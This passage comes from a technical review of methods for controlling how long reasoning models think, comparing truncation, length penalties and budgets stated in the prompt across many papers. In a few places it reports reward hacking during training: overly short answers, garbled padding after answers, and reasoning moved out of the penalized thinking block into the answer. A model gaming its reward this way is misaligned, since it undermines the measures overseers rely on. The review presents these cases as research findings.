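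One observation in *Part I* seems to go against this. During training without masking, endless repetition made up a growing share of the overlong attempts, while with masking its share fell and stayed low. *Part I* takes this to mean that masking helps the model learn when a response is complete. However, if masking allows more attempts to run long for good reasons, the share of repetitive ones will fall even if their number does not.

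The disagreement at 8K is harder to explain. He and colleagues had even more cutoffs than Liu, Yang and colleagues, so masking should have helped them more. Both teams also tested with a limit of 32K, so the test doesn't explain the difference. The problems may matter, because at the 8K stage Liu, Yang and colleagues used fairly easy ones, most of which DeepSeek-R1 solved in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Many attempts would then finish, leaving enough to learn from even with masking. He and colleagues had deliberately added hard problems, and they suggest that the growing number of masked attempts left too few for each update. The choice of average may also matter, because only He and colleagues compared the two ways of computing it. To settle the question, someone would have to vary the limit, the problems and the average separately, with a single starting model.

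Masking also doesn't necessarily stop a model's responses from getting shorter. In the 8K stage run by Liu, Yang and colleagues, average length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 in the first 600 steps. That run probably used masking, since masking worked better at this limit. If so, responses got shorter without any penalty for exceeding the limit, because the model learned only from attempts that fit within 8K.

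### Changing the limit during training

Developers can change the limit during training. DeepScaleR's developers trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, starting with a short limit and raising it in stages. This is meant to save computing time by keeping early attempts short and allowing longer ones once the model can make use of them. Liu, Yang and colleagues adopted the approach, as did He and colleagues. ThinkPrune instead lowers the limit to make responses shorter. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe it as plain truncation with a limit that its developers choose anew for each of three stages. Lowering the limit gradually should leave more finished attempts to learn from at each stage than imposing the final limit at once, when nearly every attempt on a hard problem might run over.

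Starting with a lower token limit does not seem to do lasting damage. He and colleagues trained one model with a 16K limit throughout and another with an 8K limit for 540 steps, then 16K. When the limit rose, the second model's responses immediately began to grow longer and more accurate, and it caught up with the first within about 500 steps. Both ended at about 60% on AIME 2024, and the staged run saved roughly 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

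Liu, Yang and colleagues found that the 8K stage helped in the long run. It lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the model then reached 56.7% in the 16K stage, while a model that skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8%. The researchers suspect that the strict limit forces a small model to compress a style of reasoning it had copied from a much larger one, so that it later does more useful work per token. Extra training alone is not a very good explanation for the gain. The model that went through both stages did train for 1,200 more steps, which might have helped regardless of the limit, but extending the 8K stage to 1,600 or 2,300 steps brought no further improvement at 16K.

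Responses get longer again in the later stages. This could reflect the higher limit, harder problems or both, because the problems changed along with the limit. We therefore can't tell from these runs whether the model uses the extra room for harder problems. Liu, Yang and colleagues increased the share of challenging problems at 16K and kept only about 2,500 hard ones at 24K. At the start of each stage, He and colleagues removed every problem that the model had solved consistently in the stage before.

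In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 104-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone in two runs that differed only in their token limit, 16K or 32K. The 32K run produced responses nearly twice as long but only marginally more reward. The gain would probably have been larger if the extra tokens had gone mainly to problems that needed them.

Easy problems provide more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues found that responses to simple questions kept getting longer during training, even though the model already answered those questions correctly on the first attempt. They call this length inertia and conclude that the model uses whatever tokens are available instead of adapting to the problem.

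This growth contrasts with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose responses shrank to well below the limit. That model started out writing far more than its limit allowed, whereas a base model tends to start with short responses and has to learn to write long ones. The training objective also mattered. Tang and colleagues did not divide by length in this phase, so a long right answer influenced the update more than a short one. When they did divide by length, responses stayed about as long as before. The growth therefore came largely from the objective, and the limit mainly determined how long responses could get.

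In another run, the team at first rewarded a loosely defined format that did not require the response to end after the answer. Responses grew much longer while the reward stayed flat, because the model was adding garbled text after its answer. The growth stopped once the team allowed only properly ended responses to earn credit. The model had learned to stop only when stopping affected its score, and the extra length was unrelated to the difficulty of the problem.

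### Lifting the limit after training

A model that has learned only a habit of writing to a certain length should keep to that length when the limit is removed. A model that has learned to work within a particular limit may also keep to it, because it can't notice a higher limit until it passes the point where the old one would have stopped it. Testing a model with a higher limit can therefore show how firmly training has fixed the length of its output, but can't easily show which of the two it has learned.

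The model that He and colleagues trained with an 8K-token limit averaged about 5,400 tokens per response on AIME 2024 when the limit was raised to 32K. The model it started from averaged 12,500 tokens with the same 32K limit and was about as accurate. The trained model therefore kept its shorter style when it had room to write more, and much of what the original model wrote on these problems had evidently been unnecessary.

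The habit hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter model more. Before the truncation training, it averaged almost 16,000 tokens on AIME, so the test must have allowed far more than any of the three training limits. After training at 4,096 tokens, it averaged only 2,481 there and scored 19.2% instead of 28.9%. Longer reasoning would probably have helped on some of these problems, but the model no longer produced it. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that the model estimates how many tokens a problem needs and then uses the tokens available.

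An average length of 5,400 tokens doesn't show whether a model has learned that its attempts end at 8,000 tokens or has only become more concise. If it had learned the limit, many responses in a 32K test should finish just before 8,000 tokens, perhaps with a hasty guess, and few should go beyond it. If it had only become more concise, the number of responses should fall smoothly as length increases past 8,000. The distribution of lengths around the old limit would be a much better test than the average.

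There is some evidence against a hard stop at higher limits. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested the two models from their 32K stage with limits of 32K and 64K.

| Trained at 32K | Limit in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With masking | 32K | 70.2% | 62.3% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| With masking | 64K | 72.4% | 64.5% | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| Without masking | 32K | 71.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 48.0% |
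| Without masking | 64K | 73.0% | 64.8% | 54.5% | 48.7% |

LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. Both models did better on all four tests when they were allowed more tokens. Even the model trained without masking, which was penalized for every cutoff, gained 1.6 points of accuracy on AIME 2024. Sampling noise aside, at least 1.6% of its attempts reached a right answer between 32K and 64K tokens, so training had not taught it to always finish before 32K.

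The developers of DeepCoder, a coding model, had suggested that masking prepares a model for longer limits. The table only weakly supports this. On the two mathematics tests, the masked model gained slightly more from the higher limit. Liu, Yang and colleagues emphasize that the unmasked model stayed ahead at 64K, but its lead in mathematics was only 0.6 and 0.3 points, and they put the standard deviation of a single AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points. Its 3-point lead on the newer programming problems is more convincing. The unmasked model, trained with cutoffs counted as failures at 32K, could at least still benefit from 64K.

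In all these experiments, the prompt did not indicate which limit applied. Tang and colleagues added this information in the last stage of training their trillion-parameter model. They sorted problems into three levels of difficulty, with limits of 4K, 16K and 64K tokens, and gave each level its own system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the problem. When they ran the finished model on the same test problems with each prompt, it averaged 2,353 tokens with the 4K prompt, 8,085 with the 16K prompt and 20,817 with the 64K prompt.

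Since the test problems were the same, the difference in length came from the prompt. The token limit and the difficulty of the problems always went together in training, so the model may have learned to associate each prompt with either one. Either way, it learned three typical lengths instead of one. It did not make up for a prompt that allowed too few tokens. On a hard contest from February 2026, it scored 52.5% with the shortest setting and 78.4% with the longest.

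## Training with length penalties

A fixed token limit doesn't penalize length in responses that stay under it. To shorten those responses, developers have to penalize length directly. The methods in this section do this only through the score or the cutoff. They don't also state a target length in the prompt, as L1 does, so the model can learn about the penalty only from its effect on training.

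### How the charges work

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared the length of each attempt with that of other attempts at the same problem. Liu, Zhou and colleagues give the amount added to the score as

$$s = \begin{cases} q & \text{if right} \\ \min(0,\, q) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases} \qquad q = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

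where $\ell$ is the attempt's length and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A right answer gains 0.5 if it is the shortest attempt and loses 0.5 if it is the longest. A wrong answer can lose from its length but never gain.

The penalty per token therefore depends on how much the attempts vary in length. If they range from 300 to 800 tokens, another 100 tokens adds 0.2 to the penalty. If they range from 3,000 to 8,000, another 100 adds only 0.02. Under the marginal stopping rule, the penalty per token was the same for all problems, but here it is larger for problems with uniformly short attempts, which are mostly easy ones. The pressure to shorten attempts also never ends, because some attempt is always the longest.

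LASER, a method from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, gives correct answers a bonus of 0.5 if they fit within a target length. A correct answer that exceeds the target still scores 1. Responses are cut off only at 16,384 tokens, so truncation is rare. A variant, LASER-D, sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems. The training code classifies a problem as easy if more than two thirds of the attempts are correct and as hard if fewer than one third are. About every 20 steps, it also samples attempts at about 500 monitoring problems. For each difficulty level, it then picks the shortest target within which at least one correct answer is expected to fit.

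With eight attempts per problem, this calculation assumes six correct answers on an easy problem, three on a medium one and one on a hard one. The target must therefore be long enough for a sixth of the attempts at easy problems, a third of those at medium problems and all of those at hard problems. The hard target therefore stayed near 16,384 tokens throughout training, while the medium target fell from over 10,000 to between 3,000 and 4,000.

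Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, take the budget $b$ from the median length of the right attempts in each group of ten. The score is

$$r = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\ \cos(\pi \ell / 2b) + 0.8\big) & \text{if right and } \ell < b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer gets full reward if its length is at most about 87% of the median for correct attempts, and 0.8 if it is just below the median. At or above the median it gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. If only one attempt is correct, its own length is the median, so by this formula it also gets 0. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts therefore learns nothing from that problem.

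The group of eight attempts from the previous section shows how much these rewards differ. Each unfinished attempt counts as wrong and has a length of 8,000 tokens.

| Attempt | Kimi k1.5 | LASER, target 4,096 | HMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, 7,500 tokens | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 7,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
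| Unfinished (three attempts) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

*DLER* (2025) returns to a plain cutoff, penalizing attempts that exceed a length limit, but changes other parts of training. It scales rewards by their spread over the whole batch instead of over one problem's attempts, allows larger updates, and drops problems whose attempts lack a useful mix of outcomes. On AIME 2024, the full recipe used fewer tokens and recovered the accuracy lost with batch-wise scaling alone.

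### The training code measures difficulty

The training code adapts Kimi k1.5's penalty, LASER-D and HMPO to each problem. It uses a whole group of finished and checked attempts at the same problem, which the model doesn't have while writing. The score can therefore reflect difficulty without the model having to estimate it. LASER-D, for example, would set a short target on easy problems and a long one on hard problems even if the model wrote in the same style on all of them.

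This measurement stops when training ends, so any difference that remains must come from the weights. But the weights may encode only a shortcut, such as recognizing familiar kinds of question or stopping after checking an answer, rather than an estimate of how many tokens a question needs.

LASER with a single target length and DLER with a single length limit don't adjust the length penalty to a problem's difficulty. Comparing them with the adaptive methods shows whether including measured difficulty in the reward changes how a model divides its tokens between problems.

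### Length on easy and hard problems

Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with several of these rewards. They also tried Efficient Reasoning, which resembles Kimi k1.5's penalty but applies only to correct answers. Each cell gives accuracy and average length in tokens, and the last column is the AIME length divided by the MATH500 length.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Ratio |
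|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83.9%; 5,042 | 28.9%; 15,956 | 3.2 |
| Cutoff at 8,192 | 81.8%; 1,795 | 24.8%; 4,465 | 2.5 |
| LASER, target 2,048 | 83.6%; 1,913 | 29.2%; 4,815 | 2.5 |
| LASER-D, lowest target 2,048 | 82.2%; 1,623 | 31.0%; 5,158 | 3.2 |
| LASER-D, lowest target 1,024 | 83.0%; 1,362 | 30.6%; 4,991 | 3.7 |
| Efficient Reasoning, weight 0.2 | 78.1%; 1,135 | 28.1%; 5,628 | 5.0 |

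Measuring difficulty made a difference. LASER with a single target narrowed the relative gap in length between easy and hard problems as much as the cutoff did. LASER-D with the same lowest target preserved that gap, but it cut length by the same percentage, about 68%, on both tests. Only the lower target made the model distinguish slightly more between the two tests than it had before.

Efficient Reasoning widened the gap in length between easy and hard problems the most, as expected from a penalty that rises when attempts are uniformly short. However, accuracy fell by 5.8 points on the easy test and by only 0.8 on the hard one. The model wrote too little on easy problems, even though it had tokens to spare. A large gap in length therefore does not prove that a model gives each problem the tokens it needs.

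The weight of this penalty had surprisingly little effect. Average length on MATH500 stayed between 1,069 and 1,228 tokens across weights from 0.05 to 0.4. This is probably because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the scores. When every attempt at a problem is right, the scores differ only in the length term, so the division cancels the weight and even a tiny penalty produces full-sized advantages.

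*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested two released 7-billion-parameter models under identical conditions. One was trained with DLER and the other with LASER-DE, a version of LASER-D that is more lenient towards long wrong answers.

| 7B model | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 92.2%; 4,026 | 82.5%; 7,668 | 55.1%; 13,088 | 39.9%; 14,240 |
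| LASER-DE | 92.6%; 1,883 | 83.0%; 3,381 | 53.5%; 5,890 | 37.4%; 6,324 |
| DLER | 92.4%; 1,438 | 83.5%; 2,262 | 50.6%; 3,241 | 33.6%; 3,357 |

LASER-DE reduced length by 53 to 56% on all four tests. DLER reduced it by 64% on MATH500 and by about 75% on the two AIME tests, where accuracy also fell by 4.5 and 6.3 points. DLER's single limit thus shortened responses most on the problems where shortening hurt accuracy most, as truncation did in the previous section. LASER-DE's difficulty-aware reward avoided much of this loss, but its effect still looks like general shortening.

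HMPO had similar effects across subjects, although Zheng and colleagues trained only on mathematics. Responses from their 122-billion-parameter model became 16 to 23% shorter on each of five tests, with almost no change in accuracy. Average response lengths on these tests had originally ranged from about 4,000 to 24,000 tokens. Responses from a 9-billion-parameter model shortened most on LiveCodeBench, by 61%, where they had been longest and least accurate. Accuracy there fell by only 0.3 points, so responses to difficult problems can contain a lot of unnecessary text.

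A model can learn to cut some easily recognized waste without predicting how long its reasoning will be. In one AIME 2026 problem, the original 9B model spent about 800 characters on whether a difference between whole numbers had to be a whole number. After HMPO training, its reasoning on the problem fell from 41,349 characters to 7,483, and the answer was still correct. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to classify reasoning steps during training with LASER-DE. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the classified behaviours to just above 10%, while the shares of verification and enumeration stayed stable.

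### Growth on problems the model always solves

Wu and colleagues studied how response length changes when the reward doesn't penalize it. They chose problems that a model solved in every attempt at the start of training, then tracked its responses to them during ordinary GRPO training. Such problems provide no training signal of their own, since their advantages are all zero. The responses still grew longer, on both training problems and held-out test problems. Fine-tuning the same starting model on worked solutions also lengthened the responses.

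This must be a side effect of training on other material. Wu and colleagues propose that training on hard problems rewards words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning, and that the model then uses them more on easy problems too because the same weights handle both. They found that these words became more frequent on both easy and hard problems, with a larger rise on the hard ones. The count alone is weak support, since longer responses usually contain more such words.

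Their remedy provides better evidence. When every response to a problem is correct, the training code truncates any that is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average and scores it again, so a response that loses its answer counts as wrong. The rule affected fewer than 0.5% of responses, yet adding it to the rest of the recipe shortened responses by 35% on AMC, from 4,851 to 3,140 tokens, and by 25% on AIME 2024, from 6,879 to 5,151. Accuracy changed by less than a point on either test.

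Discouraging a few rambling answers to problems the model already solved thus shortened its work on hard ones too. If the model set its length from a separate estimate for each problem, such a small change on easy problems should have had little effect elsewhere. The result fits a length habit shared across problems much better, and it agrees with the length inertia that Tang and colleagues observed on simple questions.

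### Length changes caused by the loss

An algorithm can also change response length through the way it computes the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) raises the possibility that this happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses grew throughout training. The paper points to the original GRPO formula, which divides by response length and so favours short right answers and long wrong ones. Several popular open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method with a second network, also divide by length, although the PPO objective doesn't include this step.

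The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length. According to Wang and colleagues, it also removes the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

This bias can make a model appear to sense how hard a problem is. The bias favours shorter responses on easy problems, where most attempts are right, and longer ones on hard problems, where most are wrong. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses this dependence on accuracy but describes the effect as small in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong attempts roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens.

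The experimental evidence is mixed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on right and wrong attempts produces longer outputs than training on right ones alone, which suggests that the wrong attempts contribute to the extra length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones under GRPO, but this is weaker evidence because wrong answers were already longer in models without this training. Wu and colleagues found evidence against the simple account. When they weighted all tokens equally, responses on AIME 2024 lengthened from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens. Removing the division can thus introduce a new pressure towards length, as it did for Tang and colleagues.

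Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analyse PPO. It gives each token its own advantage, based on the second network's predictions. The final reward counts fully for the last token and shrinks by a factor $d$, usually 0.95, for each token further back. A hundred tokens before the end, less than 1% of it is left. The total credit is therefore about the same for any long response, and averaging it over $T$ tokens gives a loss of roughly

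$$-\frac{R}{T(1-d)}$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the network's last prediction. For a failure with $R = -0.5$, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses after failures and shorter ones after successes. The update can't change the length of an attempt that is already on the page, so the effect has to work through the size of the push. Training discourages each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one.

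They tested this with four olympiad problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B failed to solve even with extensive sampling. Every attempt received a reward of −0.5, so there were no correct answers to reinforce and longer responses earned nothing extra. The loss still fell as responses grew longer. Someone who saw only the lengths might have concluded that the model was learning to think harder about hard problems.

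GRPO had the opposite effect on four unsolvable problems. All the advantages were zero, leaving only the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur less of this penalty. The problems were unsolvable in both cases, and whether responses grew or shrank depended on the algorithm.

Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation behind Dr. GRPO, because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as to the divisor. They attribute changes in response length to the end-of-sequence token instead. Discouraging a wrong attempt makes the model less likely to stop at the point where that attempt ended, while encouraging a right one makes it more likely to. Both explanations predict longer responses after failures and shorter ones after successes, so observing that pattern doesn't show which is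 correct.

Fatemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model with PPO, without a length penalty, on just eight problems that it could sometimes solve. Average length fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965 on MATH500 and from 12,104 to 6,752 on AIME 2024, while accuracy fell by about three points on each. The cut on MATH500 is nearly as large as LASER's, and the ratio of average length on AIME 2024 to that on MATH500 rose from 2.5 to 3.4. Shorter responses and a wider relative gap between easy and hard problems can therefore both occur without a length penalty, so comparing a penalized model only with its starting point doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

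Response length can follow problem difficulty even when the reward doesn't check answers. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to produce properly formatted answers of a preferred length, which was half the 3,072-token limit for every problem. The model still wrote more on harder MATH500 problems, and its responses grew most on those problems midway through training. The reward contained no information about difficulty, so this tendency must have come from earlier training.

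### Rewards that push too far

Xin and colleagues also reproduced an earlier reward that added the fraction of the token limit used to the score for correctness. Under a limit of 3,072 tokens, each additional 1,000 tokens raised the reward by about 0.33, whether or not they helped. Responses lengthened rapidly, and by step 54 the limit cut off 52.9% of attempts. Accuracy fell badly because many responses ended before reaching an answer. Since this reward was a bonus for length, the result shows how readily a model's behavior changes in response to a length term, but not what a penalty does.

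Xin and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they set the preferred length to a tenth of the limit, or about 300 tokens. Responses shrank throughout training, and accuracy declined after an early rise.

Penalizing length relative to other attempts can cause similar harm. In the Efficient Reasoning run, accuracy on the training problems fell at first while the total reward rose. Liu, Zhou and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking through overly short answers, particularly to simple questions. MATH500 scores, which fell from 83.9% before training to between 74.4% and 78.1%, support this interpretation. One would expect an accuracy loss concentrated on easy problems if the model answered before working them out, but scores alone can't show that it did.

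Zheng and colleagues report a more extreme case from Thinkless, a method that trains a model to choose between a short mode and a thinking mode. In their reproduction, a 9B model settled almost entirely on the short mode within ten steps. It averaged 560 tokens on AIME 2025 and scored 13.8%, compared with about 25,000 tokens and 85.2% for the original model. It can hardly have worked through most of the problems in 560 tokens. This evidence comes from a competing team, which blames an earlier fine-tuning stage for much of the damage. The same method pushed a 35B model into the thinking mode instead.

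HMPO also loses accuracy if training runs too long. Its budget tightens as the model gets more concise, and at least half of the right answers in each group always score zero. On the 9B model, AIME 2025 accuracy held at 84.6% through training step 16 and dropped sharply after step 20, as training began to remove reasoning the model needed. Zheng and colleagues therefore monitored accuracy and response length on test problems and kept a version of the model from before the drop.

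## Training with a budget stated in the prompt

A model trained under a hidden limit or penalty can't write briefly for one user and at length for another. Putting a token budget in the prompt makes this possible, but only if the model has learned to follow it. The developers of s1, an early open reasoning model, found that it did not reliably keep to a stated token count. Several teams have since trained models to keep to a budget by making the reward depend on the number in the prompt.

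### The two rewards in L1

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started from DeepScaleR's 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each training problem, they drew a whole number between 100 and 4,000 at random and added a sentence such as "Think for 2000 tokens" to the prompt. They call their method length controlled policy optimization (LCPO). The score in its Exact version is

$$r = c - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

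where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the requested length and $\ell$ the actual length. With $\alpha$ at 0.0003, missing the request by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3.

After 700 steps of Exact training, they trained the model for another 120 steps, adding the Max version for prompts that set a maximum instead of an exact length:

$$r = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - \ell) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

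The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. For a request of 2,000 tokens, and assuming the same $\alpha$ in both versions, the scores are:

| Length | Exact, right | Exact, wrong | Max, right | Max, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under Exact, the model has to use its whole token budget even if it finds the answer early, so it doesn't need to judge the problem. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, the scores still differ because the attempts have different lengths, so training pushes the model towards the requested length even on problems it can't solve.

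Max penalizes overruns, and it also increases the reward for a right answer with every token saved, until the answer is about 1,667 tokens below the maximum. The model therefore benefits from judging when it has done enough work. Suppose the maximum is 2,000 and the model has a 50% chance of being right if it answers after 1,000 tokens. Its expected score is 0.4. If it continues to 2,000 tokens, a right answer earns only 0.5, so continuing improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of being right above 80%. With a maximum of 4,000, the same extra work doesn't reduce the reward, since a right answer gets full reward up to about 2,333 tokens. How much further thinking reduces the reward therefore depends on the maximum, which the model can read in its prompt.

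Like a discount factor, however, Max gives little reason to abandon a hopeless problem.

### How well L1 keeps to the number

Aggarwal and Welleck tested requests of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics, the average length under Exact was within about 3% of the request. This average understates how far individual responses missed the request, because long and short responses cancel out. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel, was 18%, or roughly 370 tokens on a request of 2,048.

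The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. The average error was 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge. The larger errors came mainly at high budgets on tests such as MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where long reasoning is mostly unnecessary. Another 500 training steps cut the average error to 11% on general reasoning and 24% on general knowledge, and the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10%, but slightly lowered accuracy at high budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that keeping closer to the budget left the model less room to write longer on hard problems.

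L1 had no countdown as it wrote, so a model can learn to approximate a requested length without one. It might track how much it has written, or pick a style at the start that usually produces about the right length. Researchers could test which it does by inserting a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text early in a response. A model that tracks its length should then shorten the rest.

Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of the budget brought a similar gain. The table gives AIME accuracy for requests of 1,024 tokens and for the main setting, presumably 3,600 tokens.

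| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact, 1,024 tokens | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Exact, main setting | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max, 1,024 tokens | 16.3% | 11.9% |
| L1-Max, main setting | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| Trained with a 4K limit, no stated budget | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| Starting model, trained with a 24K limit | 40.2% | 27.3% |

Controlling length lowered accuracy on these hard problems, but averaged over all four mathematics tests, L1-Exact scored only about 1% below the model trained with a plain 4K limit, and L1-Max matched it. On the general reasoning tests GPQA and LSAT, accuracy also rose steadily with the budget, though the relationship was weaker on MMLU.

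In one example, L1-Exact was asked for the largest possible real part of a complex expression. With 512 tokens, it incorrectly added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, and so answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, and the correct answer, 540. More generally, words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones.

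In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained their own L1-Max from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and gave it a maximum of 3,600 tokens. It averaged 572 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 1,753 on MATH500, and 5,214 on the much harder AIME 2025, which is 45% over the maximum. These differences may not show that training taught the model to judge how much work a problem needs, since the starting model's averages already differed widely, at 2,865, 5,327 and 14,444 tokens. The ratio of AIME length to MATH500 length rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

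In *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the Korean company NAVER Cloud applied L1's two rewards to a much larger range of lengths. To speed up learning, it drew the budget from only five values (1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens) and added "Think for maximum N tokens" to the prompt. It trained for about 300 steps with Exact to teach control, then about 100 with Max to shorten the reasoning where possible. A model trained this way could learn five typical lengths without learning what the numbers mean, whereas L1's random draws cover the whole range.

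Other rewards for stated budgets follow the same two patterns. In *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), the prompt requests an exact number of thinking tokens, and the length reward is highest at that number and falls to zero at twice that number. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) multiplies the score for correctness by a factor that declines gradually once the model exceeds its budget. Early in that training, the model did no less work, but learned to close its thinking block quickly and continue reasoning at length in the answer, where tokens did not count towards the penalty.

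### Announcing the budget during generation

L1 has to estimate how much of its budget it has used. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mostly removes the need for this by inserting special control tokens into the text at each eighth of the budget, so a model with a budget of 4,000 tokens gets an update every 500. Anthropic's token countdown for some Claude models has a similar purpose, but gives counts instead of fractions.

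Training began with fine-tuning on 41,000 worked solutions. Wen and colleagues set each solution's budget by rounding its length up to the next multiple of 50 tokens, so a 1,930-token solution would get a budget of 1,950. They intended the leftover tokens to teach the model to stop when it is done, but with fewer than 50 left over, the model mainly learns that solutions use almost their entire budgets.

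Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of up to 0.7 for correctness, 0.15 for format and 0.15 for length. The length part is

$$0.15 \cdot \max\left(1 - \gamma \left(\frac{B - \ell}{B}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

where $B$ is the budget and $\gamma$ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for longer ones. Stopping at half the budget costs about 0.04, and exceeding the budget by a quarter costs the full 0.15. The model therefore has a mild reason to use up its allowance and a stronger one not to exceed it. The budget was 6,000 tokens at first, then 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, followed by a stage that mixed all four.

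The table gives the share of MATH500 responses that ended within their budget at different points in training.

| Budgets used in training so far | Tested at 2,000 | Tested at 4,000 | Tested at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% | 67.8% | 85.6% |
| 6,000 to 3,000 | 66.4% | 84.6% | 95.4% |
| 6,000 to 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| All, then mixed | 79.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% |

Compliance at 10,000 tokens improved even though training never used that budget and the budgets it did use moved further from it. The simplest explanation is that the model wrote less overall, so more responses fit under any limit. The share of responses within budget is therefore poor evidence that a model follows the stated budget. Wen and colleagues have better evidence in that their model's compliant responses used more of the budget than those of ThinkPrune, which learned from truncation and often stopped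 well short.

The announcements themselves seem to help. Without them, the gap between actual length and budget closed more slowly in training, and accuracy was lower. Announcing fractions of the budget worked better than inserting a token at fixed intervals of 50 or 250 tokens. However, the full method barely improved accuracy on AIME 2024, where hard problems can need more tokens than the budget allows. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, it scored 23.8%, against 23.3% for the original model when software cut off its thinking and prompted it for an answer.

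### Effort modes

In *ORBIT*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2026) replace the numeric budget with four modes, from low to extra high, each with its own prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507-Thinking with a 32K-token limit and then halved the limit three times, keeping a copy of the model from each stage. They then averaged the four copies' weights and trained the resulting model on responses it wrote under each mode's prompt, moving its token probabilities towards those of the matching copy.

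| Mode | Limit | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 81.6%; 20,100 | 74.4%; 4,400 |
| Low | 4K | 59.7%; 3,300 | 71.7%; 1,100 |
| Mid | 8K | 69.5%; 6,600 | 72.8%; 1,900 |
| High | 16K | 75.0%; 9,600 | 73.5%; 2,800 |
| Extra high | 32K | 82.6%; 15,500 | 74.5%; 5,400 |

Each cell gives accuracy and average length in tokens. The modes are clearly separate and keep the same order on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects outside mathematics. In the low mode, accuracy fell by 22 points on AIME and by less than 3 on MMLU-Pro. The model did not compensate for the low setting on problems that needed more tokens.

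Liang and colleagues also tried to train all four modes at once, giving the model each problem under every mode's prompt and token limit. The mid, high and extra-high modes became nearly identical. A response that fits within 4K tokens also fits within 32K, so a model can satisfy every limit by always writing briefly. Tang and colleagues' three system prompts did produce responses of different lengths, perhaps because each prompt was paired with problems of a different difficulty during training.

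Liang and colleagues let the user choose the mode because they consider it fundamentally difficult to estimate the least reasoning a problem requires. They compare this to finding the shortest program that produces a given output, which no algorithm can do in general. The comparison is a good argument against a perfect estimator, but it does little to show that a useful estimate is impossible. Researchers can measure how many tokens a particular model needs, and a forecast of that number could be well calibrated without being exact on every problem.

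### Budgets shared over many turns

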